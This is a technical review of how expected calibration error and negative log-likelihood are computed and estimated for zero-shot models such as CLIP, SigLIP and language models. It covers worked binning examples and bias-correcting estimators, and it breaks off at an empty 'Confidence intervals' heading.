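# Expected calibration error and negative log-likelihood as measures of reliability in zero-shot vision and language models

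## Zero-shot predictions and what reliability means

Expected calibration error (ECE) and negative log-likelihood (NLL) score the probabilities that a machine-learning model assigns to its answers. ECE is the average gap between the model's accuracy and its confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its top-ranked answer. NLL depends on the probability it assigns to the correct answer. Lower is better for both. Researchers report both for image classifiers and language models, often as evidence that users can rely on the probabilities.

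Much of that reporting concerns large pretrained models in zero-shot use. In a zero-shot evaluation, a researcher tests a pretrained model on a task without training it on that task or putting worked examples in the prompt. In computer vision, the term used to mean recognising object categories that were absent from training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) widened it to cover whole datasets that the model had not been trained on, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, which introduced OpenAI's image-text model CLIP. The pretraining data may still contain similar examples. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, and few everyday objects can be missing from them. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the language models they tested had already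 been trained on the public test sets.

The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. A user who knows this figure can expect about one answer in four to be wrong, but can't tell which. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. Model A attaches a confidence of 0.80 to every answer. Model B attaches 0.98 to 500 answers, of which 490 are right, and 0.62 to the other 500, of which 310 are right. Someone with time to check 500 of B's answers by hand should check the low-confidence half, which would leave ten errors. Model A's answers all have the same confidence, so checking any 500 would leave about 100 errors. Letting a model answer only above a confidence threshold and deferring the rest is called selective prediction, and accuracy alone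 isn't enough to predict how well it would work. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when the vision network cannot confidently tell whether something is in the way.

Zero-shot users often have no labelled examples of their own task, so they don't know how accurate the model is on it. Its accuracy on another dataset is a poor substitute. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP beat a simple supervised baseline on 16 of 27 datasets but did badly at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph nodes and counting objects.

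### How CLIP produces probabilities

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn an image or a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers in a shared space. Training raised the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowered its similarity to the other captions in the batch. Classification reuses that similarity:

1. Write one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a dog."
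2. Embed the image and every sentence.
3. Take the cosine similarity between the image and each sentence, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. Multiply each cosine by a scale factor. The products are the logits, the raw scores for the classes.
5. Apply the softmax function, which turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1.

With $c_k$ for the cosine of class $k$ and $s$ for the scale factor, the probability of class $k$ is

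$$p_k = \frac{e^{s c_k}}{\sum_j e^{s c_j}}.$$

Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, give the standard value of $s$ as 100. If an image's cosines with "dog", "wolf" and "cat" are 0.30, 0.27 and 0.25, the logits are 30, 27 and 25. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so one can subtract 30 from each before exponentiating, which gives $e^0 = 1$, $e^{-3} \approx 0.050$ and $e^{-5} \approx 0.007$. These sum to 1.057, so the probability of "dog" is 1/1.057, or about 0.95.

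Halving the multiplier to 50 shrinks the differences to 1.5 and 2.5. The three terms become 1, 0.223 and 0.082, and "dog" gets about 0.77. With no multiplier it gets 0.34, barely above the one-in-three chance of a random guess. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect on real datasets, where a softmax over CLIP's raw cosines was often close to uniform. The image, embeddings and winning class are the same in all three cases of the example, so the change in confidence comes entirely from the multiplier.

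Radford and colleagues let training adjust the factor while the model matched images to captions in batches of 32,768, and they capped it at 100 because training became unstable otherwise. Picking one class from a short list, such as three animals, is a different task, so there is no particular reason to expect 100 to suit it.

Going from 100 to 50 is an instance of temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number $T$, here 2. Raising $T$ above 1 spreads the probability out, and each of $K$ classes approaches $1/K$ as $T$ grows. With $T$ below 1 the probability is more concentrated, and the top class's share approaches 1 as $T$ approaches 0. Guo and colleagues proposed the method to correct overconfident classifiers. They freeze the model and choose the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on labelled examples held back from training. Dividing by a positive number never reorders the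 logits, so accuracy doesn't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits with this property, and that raising the temperature always makes a classifier's distribution more uncertain, as measured by entropy.

There is a catch for zero-shot use, which is that fitting $T$ takes labelled data. If the labels come from the task at hand, the confidences are no longer zero-shot, even though the answers are. Levine and colleagues get around this by fitting one temperature per CLIP model on ImageNet and reusing it on other datasets. (Language-model users know "temperature" as a dial for how varied the generated text is. The formula is the same, but people usually set that dial by hand and not to match confidence to accuracy.)

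Zero-shot probabilities also depend on the list of classes. If we add a fourth sentence, "A photo of a puppy", with a cosine of 0.29, it contributes $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$ to the sum at a multiplier of 100, and the probability of "dog" falls from 0.95 to 0.70 although the image has not changed. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (2026), an audit of image-text models on museum collections, notes that zero-shot probabilities depend on both the temperature and the number of candidate prompts. The wording of the prompts matters too. ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Radford and colleagues found that using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the class name alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3%, and that averaging the text embeddings from 80 templates added another 3.5%.

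### SigLIP's scores are not yet a distribution

*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, which, like CLIP, embeds images and texts in one space. CLIP's loss scores each image's caption relative to the other captions in the batch. SigLIP is instead trained to classify each image-text pair separately as matching or not, without comparing one text with another. The logit $z$ for a pair is the cosine similarity of its embeddings times a learned factor, plus a learned bias $b$. The sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns this logit into a number between 0 and 1.

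The scores for a list of classes therefore need not add up to 1. Suppose the logits for three classes are 2, 0 and −1. The sigmoid scores are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.27, which sum to 1.65. An evaluator who wants a confidence for the top class could report 0.88, divide it by the sum and report 0.53, or apply a softmax to the logits and report 0.84. *BiCLIP* (2026) describes the softmax as the usual practice, even though SigLIP was not trained with it. The softmax also ignores the overall level of the logits. If all three were lower by 4, the top sigmoid score would drop to 0.12, a sign that none of the labels fits the image. The softmax would still give 0.84, because any constant added to every logit, including the bias $b$, cancels.

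The choice can have large effects. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) used a method that returns a set of plausible classes for each image by adding up class probabilities until they reach a threshold. On ordinary test images, the sets averaged 568 classes with SigLIP's own sigmoid scores and about five with a softmax over the same logits. Even with the softmax, SigLIP may need different treatment from CLIP. In a study of recognising everyday postures, *Language as a Label* (2025) reports that SigLIP's scores over a closed list were flatter, and that a single temperature matched confidence to accuracy less well than it did for CLIP-type models. The paper attributes this to the lack of competition between classes in training, which is plausible, but one small task is weak evidence for it.

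### Three ways to read a probability from a language model

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Evaluators convert these into probabilities for the answers to a multiple-choice question in three main ways.

In the answer-letter format, the prompt shows the question, lists the options as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator reads the probabilities of the letters as next tokens and rescales them to sum to 1. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used this format. Each option is scored by a single token, so longer answers are not penalised for having more tokens. However, models can favour a particular letter or position regardless of the question, and the most likely next token may be the start of a preamble instead of a letter.

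**Full answer strings.** The evaluator computes the probability that the model would continue the prompt with the whole text of each option. For an option $a_i$ with tokens $a_i^1, a_i^2, \ldots$ after a prompt $x$, the score is the sum of the log-probabilities:

$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j}).$$

Each extra token lowers an answer's summed log-probability, so this scoring favors short answers. It also favors common phrases over rare ones for reasons unrelated to the question. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes this problem as confusing likelihood as an answer with likelihood as natural language. If the prompt does not list the options, probability is also split among paraphrases, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Kadavath and colleagues give this example, and for this reason would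 not expect calibrated answers unless the options are in the prompt. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, describe a hybrid that lists the options without letters and then scores their full text.

Evaluators normalise scores to correct for the length and commonness of each option. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists the usual methods, which are dividing $\ell_i$ by the number of tokens, dividing it by the number of bytes, or subtracting the log-probability of the same string without the question. These methods are meant to improve accuracy. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such evaluations, chose among four schemes partly by counting how often each did best across 15 models, and Qian and colleagues note that it compared them by accuracy. Normalisation can also change confidence.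 For example, if two four-token options have summed log-probabilities of −4 and −8, a softmax over the sums gives the first option a probability of 0.98. Dividing by length changes the scores to −1 and −2, which lowers that probability to 0.73. When options have equal length, length normalisation is temperature scaling with $T$ equal to the number of tokens, and this value is not chosen to improve calibration.

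To obtain a stated confidence, an evaluator prompts the model to give a probability along with its answer, as a percentage or in words such as "very confident". This requires no access to token probabilities, so it is the practical choice for many commercial models. The stated probability covers only the answer given, which is enough to compute ECE. With more than two options, computing NLL also requires an assumption about how the remaining probability is divided among the other options.

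Cook and Song compared these methods on the same models and the same five text-classification datasets, which have between 3 and 151 labels. The table gives averages over nine open-weight models. AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
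|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letters | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 |
| Full label strings, summed | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Full label strings, divided by length | 0.723 | 0.759 | 0.213 |
| Stated as a percentage | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Stated on a five-step verbal scale | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 |

Accuracy is nearly the same in four of the five rows, while ECE ranges from 0.150 to 0.223. The verbal scale has the best ECE and the worst AUROC, so someone choosing a method by ECE alone would get the confidences least useful for spotting errors. The comparison is a little unfair to the token-probability methods, because Cook and Song expect temperature scaling to lower those methods' ECE but did not try it. They also used only one prompt per method and dataset.

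The scoring method can even reverse a conclusion. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured the effects of quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, on small models. On 2,000 questions that asked for a choice between a correct and a made-up answer, 4-bit quantization raised the accuracy of SmolLM2-1.7B by 9.8 points with length-averaged string scores but lowered it by 13.6 points with letters. With summed scores, the change was an insignificant +0.8 points. All their models had fewer than two billion parameters, and very small models often handle lettered options poorly, so the differences may be smaller for other models. Their concern about ECE applies to models of any size. A softmax over length-averaged scores is not a probability that the model itself assigns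 to anything, and its ECE depends on the normalisation. Abbas and colleagues therefore compare ECE only between versions of the same model.

A zero-shot model's ECE or NLL depends on the model, the prompt, the list of labels and the way scores are turned into probabilities, so two papers that report different values for the same model may both be right.

### What "reliability" covers

Papers that report these scores often call a model with good scores "reliable", but readers can check that claim only if the word is defined. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the most detailed definitions. It borrows the term from engineering and defines a reliable model as one that works consistently across real-world settings. It divides reliability into three areas and tests them with ten types of task on 40 datasets of images and text.

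- **Uncertainty** is about whether a model's probabilities indicate when to trust it. The tests are calibration, selective prediction, open set recognition (detecting inputs that belong to none of the known classes) and agreement with human raters on ambiguous images. ECE belongs here.
- **Robust generalization** is about the quality of predictions on new data, both from the same source as the training data and under distribution shift, for example drawings of dogs after training on photographs. The measures include accuracy and log-likelihood, which is NLL with the sign reversed.
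- **Adaptation** is about how well a model learns from a handful of new labelled examples, including examples it helps to select.

A reliable model, on this definition, does well in all three areas without adjustments for each task. A good ECE shows success on only one test in one area. The areas overlap, since poorly calibrated confidence also worsens log-likelihood, but they are not interchangeable. Tran and colleagues found that a model's loss on its pretraining data predicted most of their other measures well, except ECE and a second calibration measure. Later authors define reliability differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines it as performing the intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly, especially under distribution shift, and treats uncertainty as a separate topic.

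Plex is useful here as a framework but much less so as evidence. Its models, ViT-Plex for images and T5-Plex for text, were pretrained, then fine-tuned on a dataset's training split, and only then evaluated. In that paper, "out of the box" means that nobody tuned the fine-tuned model again for each test, which is far from zero-shot. The adaptation tests have no zero-shot counterpart, because a zero-shot model gets no new examples to learn from. The one test that Tran and colleagues ran without fine-tuning, a form of open set recognition, used distances between the model's internal representations instead of class probabilities, so it involved neither ECE nor NLL.

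## Expected calibration error: definition and estimation

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. A model that chooses among many classes outputs a probability for each, so one can check calibration for the top-ranked class, for each class separately, or for all the probabilities together. The usual ECE measures calibration only for the top-ranked class.

### Three kinds of calibration

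Let $f(X)$ be the list of class probabilities for an input $X$, with $f_k(X)$ the entry for class $k$, and let $Y$ be the correct class. Full calibration is the strictest requirement. Among all inputs that receive the same list $p$, each class must be correct with the frequency in the list:

$$P(Y = k \mid f(X) = p) = p_k \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and } p.$$

Class-wise calibration takes one class at a time. Of all the images with a "wolf" probability of 0.2, 20% must show wolves, whatever the other classes received:

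$$P(Y = k \mid f_k(X) = q) = q \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and } q.$$

Top-label calibration concerns only the answer the model gives. With $\hat{Y}$ for the top-ranked class and $\hat{P}$ for its probability, which is the confidence, it requires

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q.$$

Full calibration implies the other two, neither of which implies the other. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives a medical example of why the lower-ranked classes can matter. A system assigns 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a long list of other conditions. The patient's treatment may well depend on whether the 10% is right, but top-label calibration covers only the 50%.

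Researchers mostly test top-label calibration because it is the easiest to measure. Full calibration conditions on the entire list of predicted probabilities, and on a task with 1,000 classes no two images are likely to receive the same list. Grouping similar lists doesn't help much, since the number of groups grows very quickly with the number of classes. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) defines an intermediate version that checks the $k$ largest probabilities together. This is the same as top-label calibration when $k = 1$ and full calibration when $k$ equals the number of classes. The paper's confidence intervals for the error require $k$ to be below 4.

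### The formula, worked by hand

Written as a formula, ECE is

$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left| P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P}) - \hat{P} \right|\,\right].$$

Nobody can compute this directly from test data, because each answer is simply right or wrong and few answers share exactly the same confidence. The standard estimate groups answers with similar confidence into $M$ bins. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ answers, with accuracy $\text{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\text{conf}_m$, then

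$$\widehat{\text{ECE}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n} \left| \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \right|.$$

Here is the calculation for 200 answers to four-option questions, with five bins of width 0.2.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 20 | 0.35 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
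| 0.4–0.6 | 30 | 0.50 | 15 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 50 | 0.72 | 32 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.020 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 83 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.060 |

The last column sums to an ECE of 0.085. The model's average confidence is 0.765 and its accuracy is 0.69, a difference of 0.075. ECE is larger because the model is slightly underconfident in the 0.2–0.4 bin, and taking absolute values stops the underconfidence from offsetting the overconfidence elsewhere. If every gap had the same sign, the two numbers would be equal.

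A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point or bar per bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points (0.72, 0.64) and (0.95, 0.83) fall below it, which indicates overconfidence. Guo and colleagues point out that the basic diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only three answers. They also define the maximum calibration error as the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.12 here.

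Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced the name "expected calibration error" (ECE) in 2015, in work on binary classifiers. Guo and colleagues applied the measure to the top-label confidence of neural networks with many classes, and it became the field's default. Reliability diagrams came from weather forecasting decades earlier. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) prefer to read the first E in ECE as "estimated", because the binned value is not an expectation.

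Papers also differ in how they average the gaps. Some average the squared gaps, which gives large gaps more weight, and report either the square root of the result (about 0.095 for the table above) or the result itself (about 0.009). These two versions and the plain average are all called ECE, so comparing papers requires checking which formula each one uses.

### What a score of zero allows

Models A and B from the previous section both have an ECE of zero because their accuracy at each confidence level equals that confidence. Yet A has the same confidence, 0.80, in all its answers, so its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and has an AUROC of 0.5. Kumar and colleagues give a two-class example in which a model outputs 0.5 for every image in a dataset of half dogs and half cats. The model is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the two apart.

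Anyone who knows a model's accuracy on a dataset can reduce its ECE on that dataset to zero by replacing every confidence with that accuracy. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues for plotting calibration together with sharpness, which reflects how much the confidences distinguish between cases. In its image-classification experiments, two methods of correcting confidences were hard to compare using diagrams that left out sharpness.

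Calibration errors can also cancel inside a bin. Suppose the 0.6–0.8 bin holds 50 answers with confidence 0.62, of which 39 are right, and 50 with confidence 0.78, of which 31 are right. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.70, so the bin adds nothing to ECE. Yet the confidence in each group is off by 0.16, and the group with higher confidence is less accurate.

Finer bins would reveal that problem, but not cancellation between different kinds of input at the same confidence. Suppose a model's confidence is always 0.8, and it is right on 90% of photographs and 70% of drawings. If the test set has equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 80%. Its exact ECE, computed from unlimited data, is then zero, even though the model is overconfident for a user who only has drawings.

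Top-label ECE also misses errors in the probabilities of lower-ranked classes. Suppose a classifier gives every image 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "cat", on a dataset with 60% dogs, 10% wolves and 30% cats. Its top-label ECE is zero, although its wolf probability is three times the actual frequency and its cat probability is a third of it. A class-wise ECE, which averages the gaps over the three classes, gives 0.13. But class-wise ECE can be small simply because there are many classes. The class gaps can't add up to more than 2, so with 1,000 equally weighted classes the score can't exceed 0.002.

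### Binning hides error

Errors can cancel inside a bin, so the binned error can be smaller than the true error. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, it is never larger, whatever the bins, because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. They also showed that, for any choice of bins and any model whose confidence varies continuously, one can construct data on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

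In one experiment on the effect of bin count, a VGG16 image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet was recalibrated on 20,000 images. Another 5,000 were used to set the bin boundaries, and the error was measured on the remaining 25,000. The measured error was around 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins. Sampling noise also grows with the number of bins, so some of the increase may not be real miscalibration.

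Adding bins and data doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) state that no estimator of ECE can be accurate for all models and all data. For example, suppose a model's confidences are all slightly different and all close to 0.5. In one case, each answer has a 50% chance of being right, so the model is almost perfectly calibrated. In another, each exact confidence value is either always right or always wrong, in no pattern, so every confidence is off by about 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25. A test set in which no confidence value occurs twice looks the same in both cases, so any estimate of the squared error must be wrong by at least 0.125 in one of them, and a larger test set doesn't help.

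In real models, accuracy usually changes gradually with confidence, and every practical estimator of expected calibration error relies on some version of that assumption.

### Small bins create error

The opposite bias comes from having too few answers per bin. Take a perfectly calibrated model and a bin of ten answers, all with confidence 0.7. The bin shows no gap only if exactly seven are right, which happens 27% of the time. Six or eight right gives a gap of 0.1, five or nine a gap of 0.2. Averaged over all outcomes, the gap is 0.11. With 1,000 answers in the bin it is 0.012. For moderately large bins, a good approximation to the average gap is

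$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_m}},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy in the bin and $n_m$ the number of answers.

Adding more bins of the same size does not reduce this bias, because ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. At a confidence of 0.7, a bin with six of ten answers right and a bin with eight of ten right both have a gap of 0.1. The table gives the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are all close to 0.7, when every bin holds the same number of answers.

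| Test questions | 10 bins | 15 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Benchmark subsets are often at the small end of this table. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, covers 57 subjects, and some have only 100 test questions. An ECE of 0.12 on one of them may be due to chance alone. Comparing it with the ECE on a subject with 1,000 questions would also be unfair, because ECE tends to be higher on the smaller subject even if the model is equally well calibrated on both. Small samples affect reliability diagrams too. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* shows diagrams with ten bins for daily rain forecasts at Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. That is at most 92 days, or about nine per bin, so chance alone would produce gaps of around 0.1.

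Roelofs and colleagues simulated how much data it takes to tell real miscalibration from noise. Detecting a calibration error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 0.10. They averaged squared gaps between confidence and accuracy and spread the confidences evenly between 0 and 1, so the exact thresholds will differ for other models. Still, most published subsets are far too small to establish an ECE of 0.02.

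*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measures how much ECE estimates vary between samples for a DeepSeek language model with 8 billion parameters. It draws 100 random subsets of each of several sizes from WinoBias, a 771-item test of gender bias, and computes the model's ECE on each. The scores vary much more between subsets of 50 than between subsets of 500. Part of that difference is an artifact of overlap, since any two subsets of 500 drawn from 771 items must share at least 229 items, and usually share over 300.

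To estimate the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get on a given test set, one can keep the model's confidences, mark each answer correct at random with probability equal to its confidence, and compute ECE with the same bins, repeating this a few hundred times. Roelofs and colleagues ran similar simulations with confidence distributions copied from real image classifiers. They found that the standard estimate is most biased when the model is perfectly calibrated, which is a problem for anyone trying to show that a method achieves good calibration.

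The noise matters much less when miscalibration is large and in one direction. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) computed the ECE of two language models on a multilingual version of MMLU with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 bins. With 10 or more bins, ECE for languages other than English stayed between 0.228 and 0.233 for LLaMA-3 and between 0.268 and 0.283 for Aya. For a model that is overconfident at every confidence level, ECE is close to average confidence minus accuracy, which doesn't depend on the bins.

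### How the number of bins can reverse a trend

Whether more accurate models appear better or worse calibrated can depend on the number of bins used to estimate ECE. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) compared BiT image classifiers that differed in size, pretraining data and pretraining length. All were fine-tuned on ImageNet and then corrected by temperature scaling. ECE was nearly linear in the error rate, but whether it rose or fell as the error rate increased depended on the number of bins.

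The explanation is that sampling noise adds more to the ECE of some models than others. Let $A$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $C$ be the confidence. The expected square of any noisy quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance. The measured squared gap in a bin with $n_i$ answers is therefore too large, on average, by

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\left(\text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[C, A]\right),$$

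with all three terms computed inside the bin. If the bin is narrow, confidence hardly varies and $\text{Var}[A]$ dominates. It equals $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for accuracy $\alpha$, which is 0.24 at an accuracy of 0.6 but 0.09 at 0.9. More accurate models therefore get a smaller penalty. Minderer and colleagues add that their confidences also tend to go together more closely with being right, which raises the covariance and lowers the penalty further.

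A made-up example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Two models each answer 10,000 questions. The less accurate model is right 60% of the time in every bin, with a true gap of 0.02, and the more accurate one is right 85% of the time, with a true gap of 0.03. The table gives the root of the expected squared gap so that the formula can be used directly.

| | True gap | 10 bins of 1,000 | 100 bins of 100 |
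|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 60% | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.053 |
| Accuracy 85% | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.047 |

With 10 bins the more accurate model looks worse calibrated, which is correct. With 100 bins it looks better.

Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins for their main results, with about 400 ImageNet images in each. By the approximation above, a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy in every bin would have an ECE of 0.016. Several of the ECEs they report lie between 0.01 and 0.03, so noise may account for much of these values. They recommend judging ECE and accuracy together, because the choice of estimator rarely changed the set of models that no other model beat on both.

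For zero-shot models on difficult tasks, the bias can instead favor the less accurate model. The term $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is largest at an accuracy of 50%, so if two models both have accuracies between 20% and 50%, the more accurate one gets the larger penalty.

### Choosing the bins

Fifteen equal-width bins are the most common choice, but there is no agreed standard. *Beyond the Final Layer* uses 10 equal-width bins for its main results, and Minderer and colleagues used 100 equal-mass bins, each holding the same number of answers.

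Equal-width bins are less informative when confidences cluster in a narrow range. In a four-option question the top answer always has a probability of at least 0.25, so the two lowest of ten bins stay empty, and most of a confident model's answers fall in the highest bin. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses equal-mass bins for this reason. It sets their number by Sturges' rule, about $\log_2 n + 1$, which gives 11 for its 1,000 questions. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses roughly the cube root of the sample size, or 14 bins for 3,000 examples. In the theory behind that choice, the best number also depends on how steeply accuracy changes with confidence, which is unknown, so 14 isn't clearly better than 10 or 20. Under the same theory, the error of binned ECE shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving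 it takes eight times as much data.

The evidence favours equal-mass bins. Roelofs and colleagues fitted curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers on three datasets and simulated new data from those curves, so they knew the true calibration error. Equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator they tried.

Stated confidences are an exception because language models often write only a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's stated confidences on MMLU were concentrated on values such as 90, 95 and 100. The ECE differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 equal-width bins, because the bin boundaries determined which of these values shared a bin. Equal-mass bins would be no better, since they would split answers with identical confidence at random. The natural solution is to give each common value its own bin,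 which removes the need to choose boundaries.

### Estimators that correct the bias

Because the sampling bias of a squared gap has a known formula, one can subtract an estimate of it. Meteorologists devised such a debiased estimator, and Kumar and colleagues analysed it for machine learning. From each bin's squared gap it subtracts

$$\frac{\text{acc}_m(1 - \text{acc}_m)}{n_m - 1}.$$

If a bin holds ten answers with confidence 0.7 and six are right, the squared gap is 0.01, and subtracting the correction of 0.027 leaves −0.017. Negative values allow the noise to cancel across bins. For a perfectly calibrated model with one confidence value per bin, the corrected terms average exactly zero. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for squared gaps, the amount of data the corrected estimator requires grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the ordinary estimator requires data in proportion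 to the number of bins. For the usual absolute gaps, they offer a correction that worked well in experiments but has no such guarantee.

Roelofs and colleagues proposed another method, ECE-sweep, which increases the number of equal-mass bins one at a time and stops just before accuracy fails to rise from one bin to the next. In realistic simulations, its bias was on average about a third smaller than that of the debiased estimator, though the debiased estimator did better on perfectly calibrated models. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its language-model measurements. The method assumes that accuracy rises with confidence. Roelofs and colleagues defend this assumption for models trained by maximum likelihood and tested on similar data. Their defence is weaker for a zero-shot model, which received no training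 on the task. If the assumption fails, the method could hide that failure from a tester who would want to find it.

Instead of using bins, smooth ECE subtracts each prediction's confidence from its outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and averages these differences over neighbouring confidences, giving closer neighbours more weight. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the method searches for a neighbourhood width that equals the resulting error, so the user has nothing to tune. A different metric with the same name uses a fixed width of 0.01.

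Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE also needs no tuning. It sorts the answers by confidence, subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome, multiplies each difference by the next, and averages the products. If the model is calibrated, neighbouring differences are unrelated and the products average out to zero. If it is overconfident, both differences tend to be negative, which makes their product positive. The estimate's expected value never exceeds the true squared ECE and is close to it when accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. Their bound on the estimate's random error holds for any model but is loose. With 1,000 answers, the estimate is guaranteed to be within about 0.10 of its expected value at least 95% of the time, but an ECE of 0.10 is only 0.01 when squared. Typical errors may be much smaller than the bound.

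*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) views binned ECE as fitting a correction to the test data, replacing each bin's confidence with its accuracy, and then measuring how far the confidences moved. In this view, the upward bias is overfitting, because a correction fitted and measured on the same data picks up noise. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *V-ECE* by cross-validation. They fit a correction on four fifths of the answers and use it on the remaining fifth only to decide whether each confidence is too high or too low. For each of these answers, they count confidence minus outcome if the correction lowers the confidence, and outcome minus confidence if it raises it. In expectation, the average equals the true ECE if all the directions are right, and wrong directions can only lower it, so the expected estimate never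 exceeds the true ECE.

Their comparison is the broadest recent test of these methods. They took the predictions of 176 two-class classifiers, learned a realistic relation between confidence and accuracy for each, and drew new labels from it, so the true calibration error was known. A version of V-ECE estimated the absolute error, which ordinary ECE measures, best by a small margin. The plain estimate with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the default version of V-ECE. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the V-ECE variants. However, estimators that reuse data in this way were better at ranking the eight models on each dataset by absolute error.

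Top-label calibration is a two-class problem, with "right" and "wrong" as the classes, so these results are directly relevant to the ECE of zero-shot models. They support 15 equal-mass bins as a reasonable default. The benchmark's classifiers used tabular data and most were already well calibrated, with a median error of 0.012, so the ranking might differ for badly overconfident language models. Berta and colleagues found that V-ECE had a clearer advantage in measuring calibration over all classes, though even there it typically recovered only about 70% of the true absolute error.

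They also split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence, which add up to the total. In the worked table at the start of this section, overconfidence accounts for 0.080 of the ECE and underconfidence for 0.005. Reporting the split takes no extra work, and it is useful because overconfidence and underconfidence need opposite corrections.

### Confidence intervals

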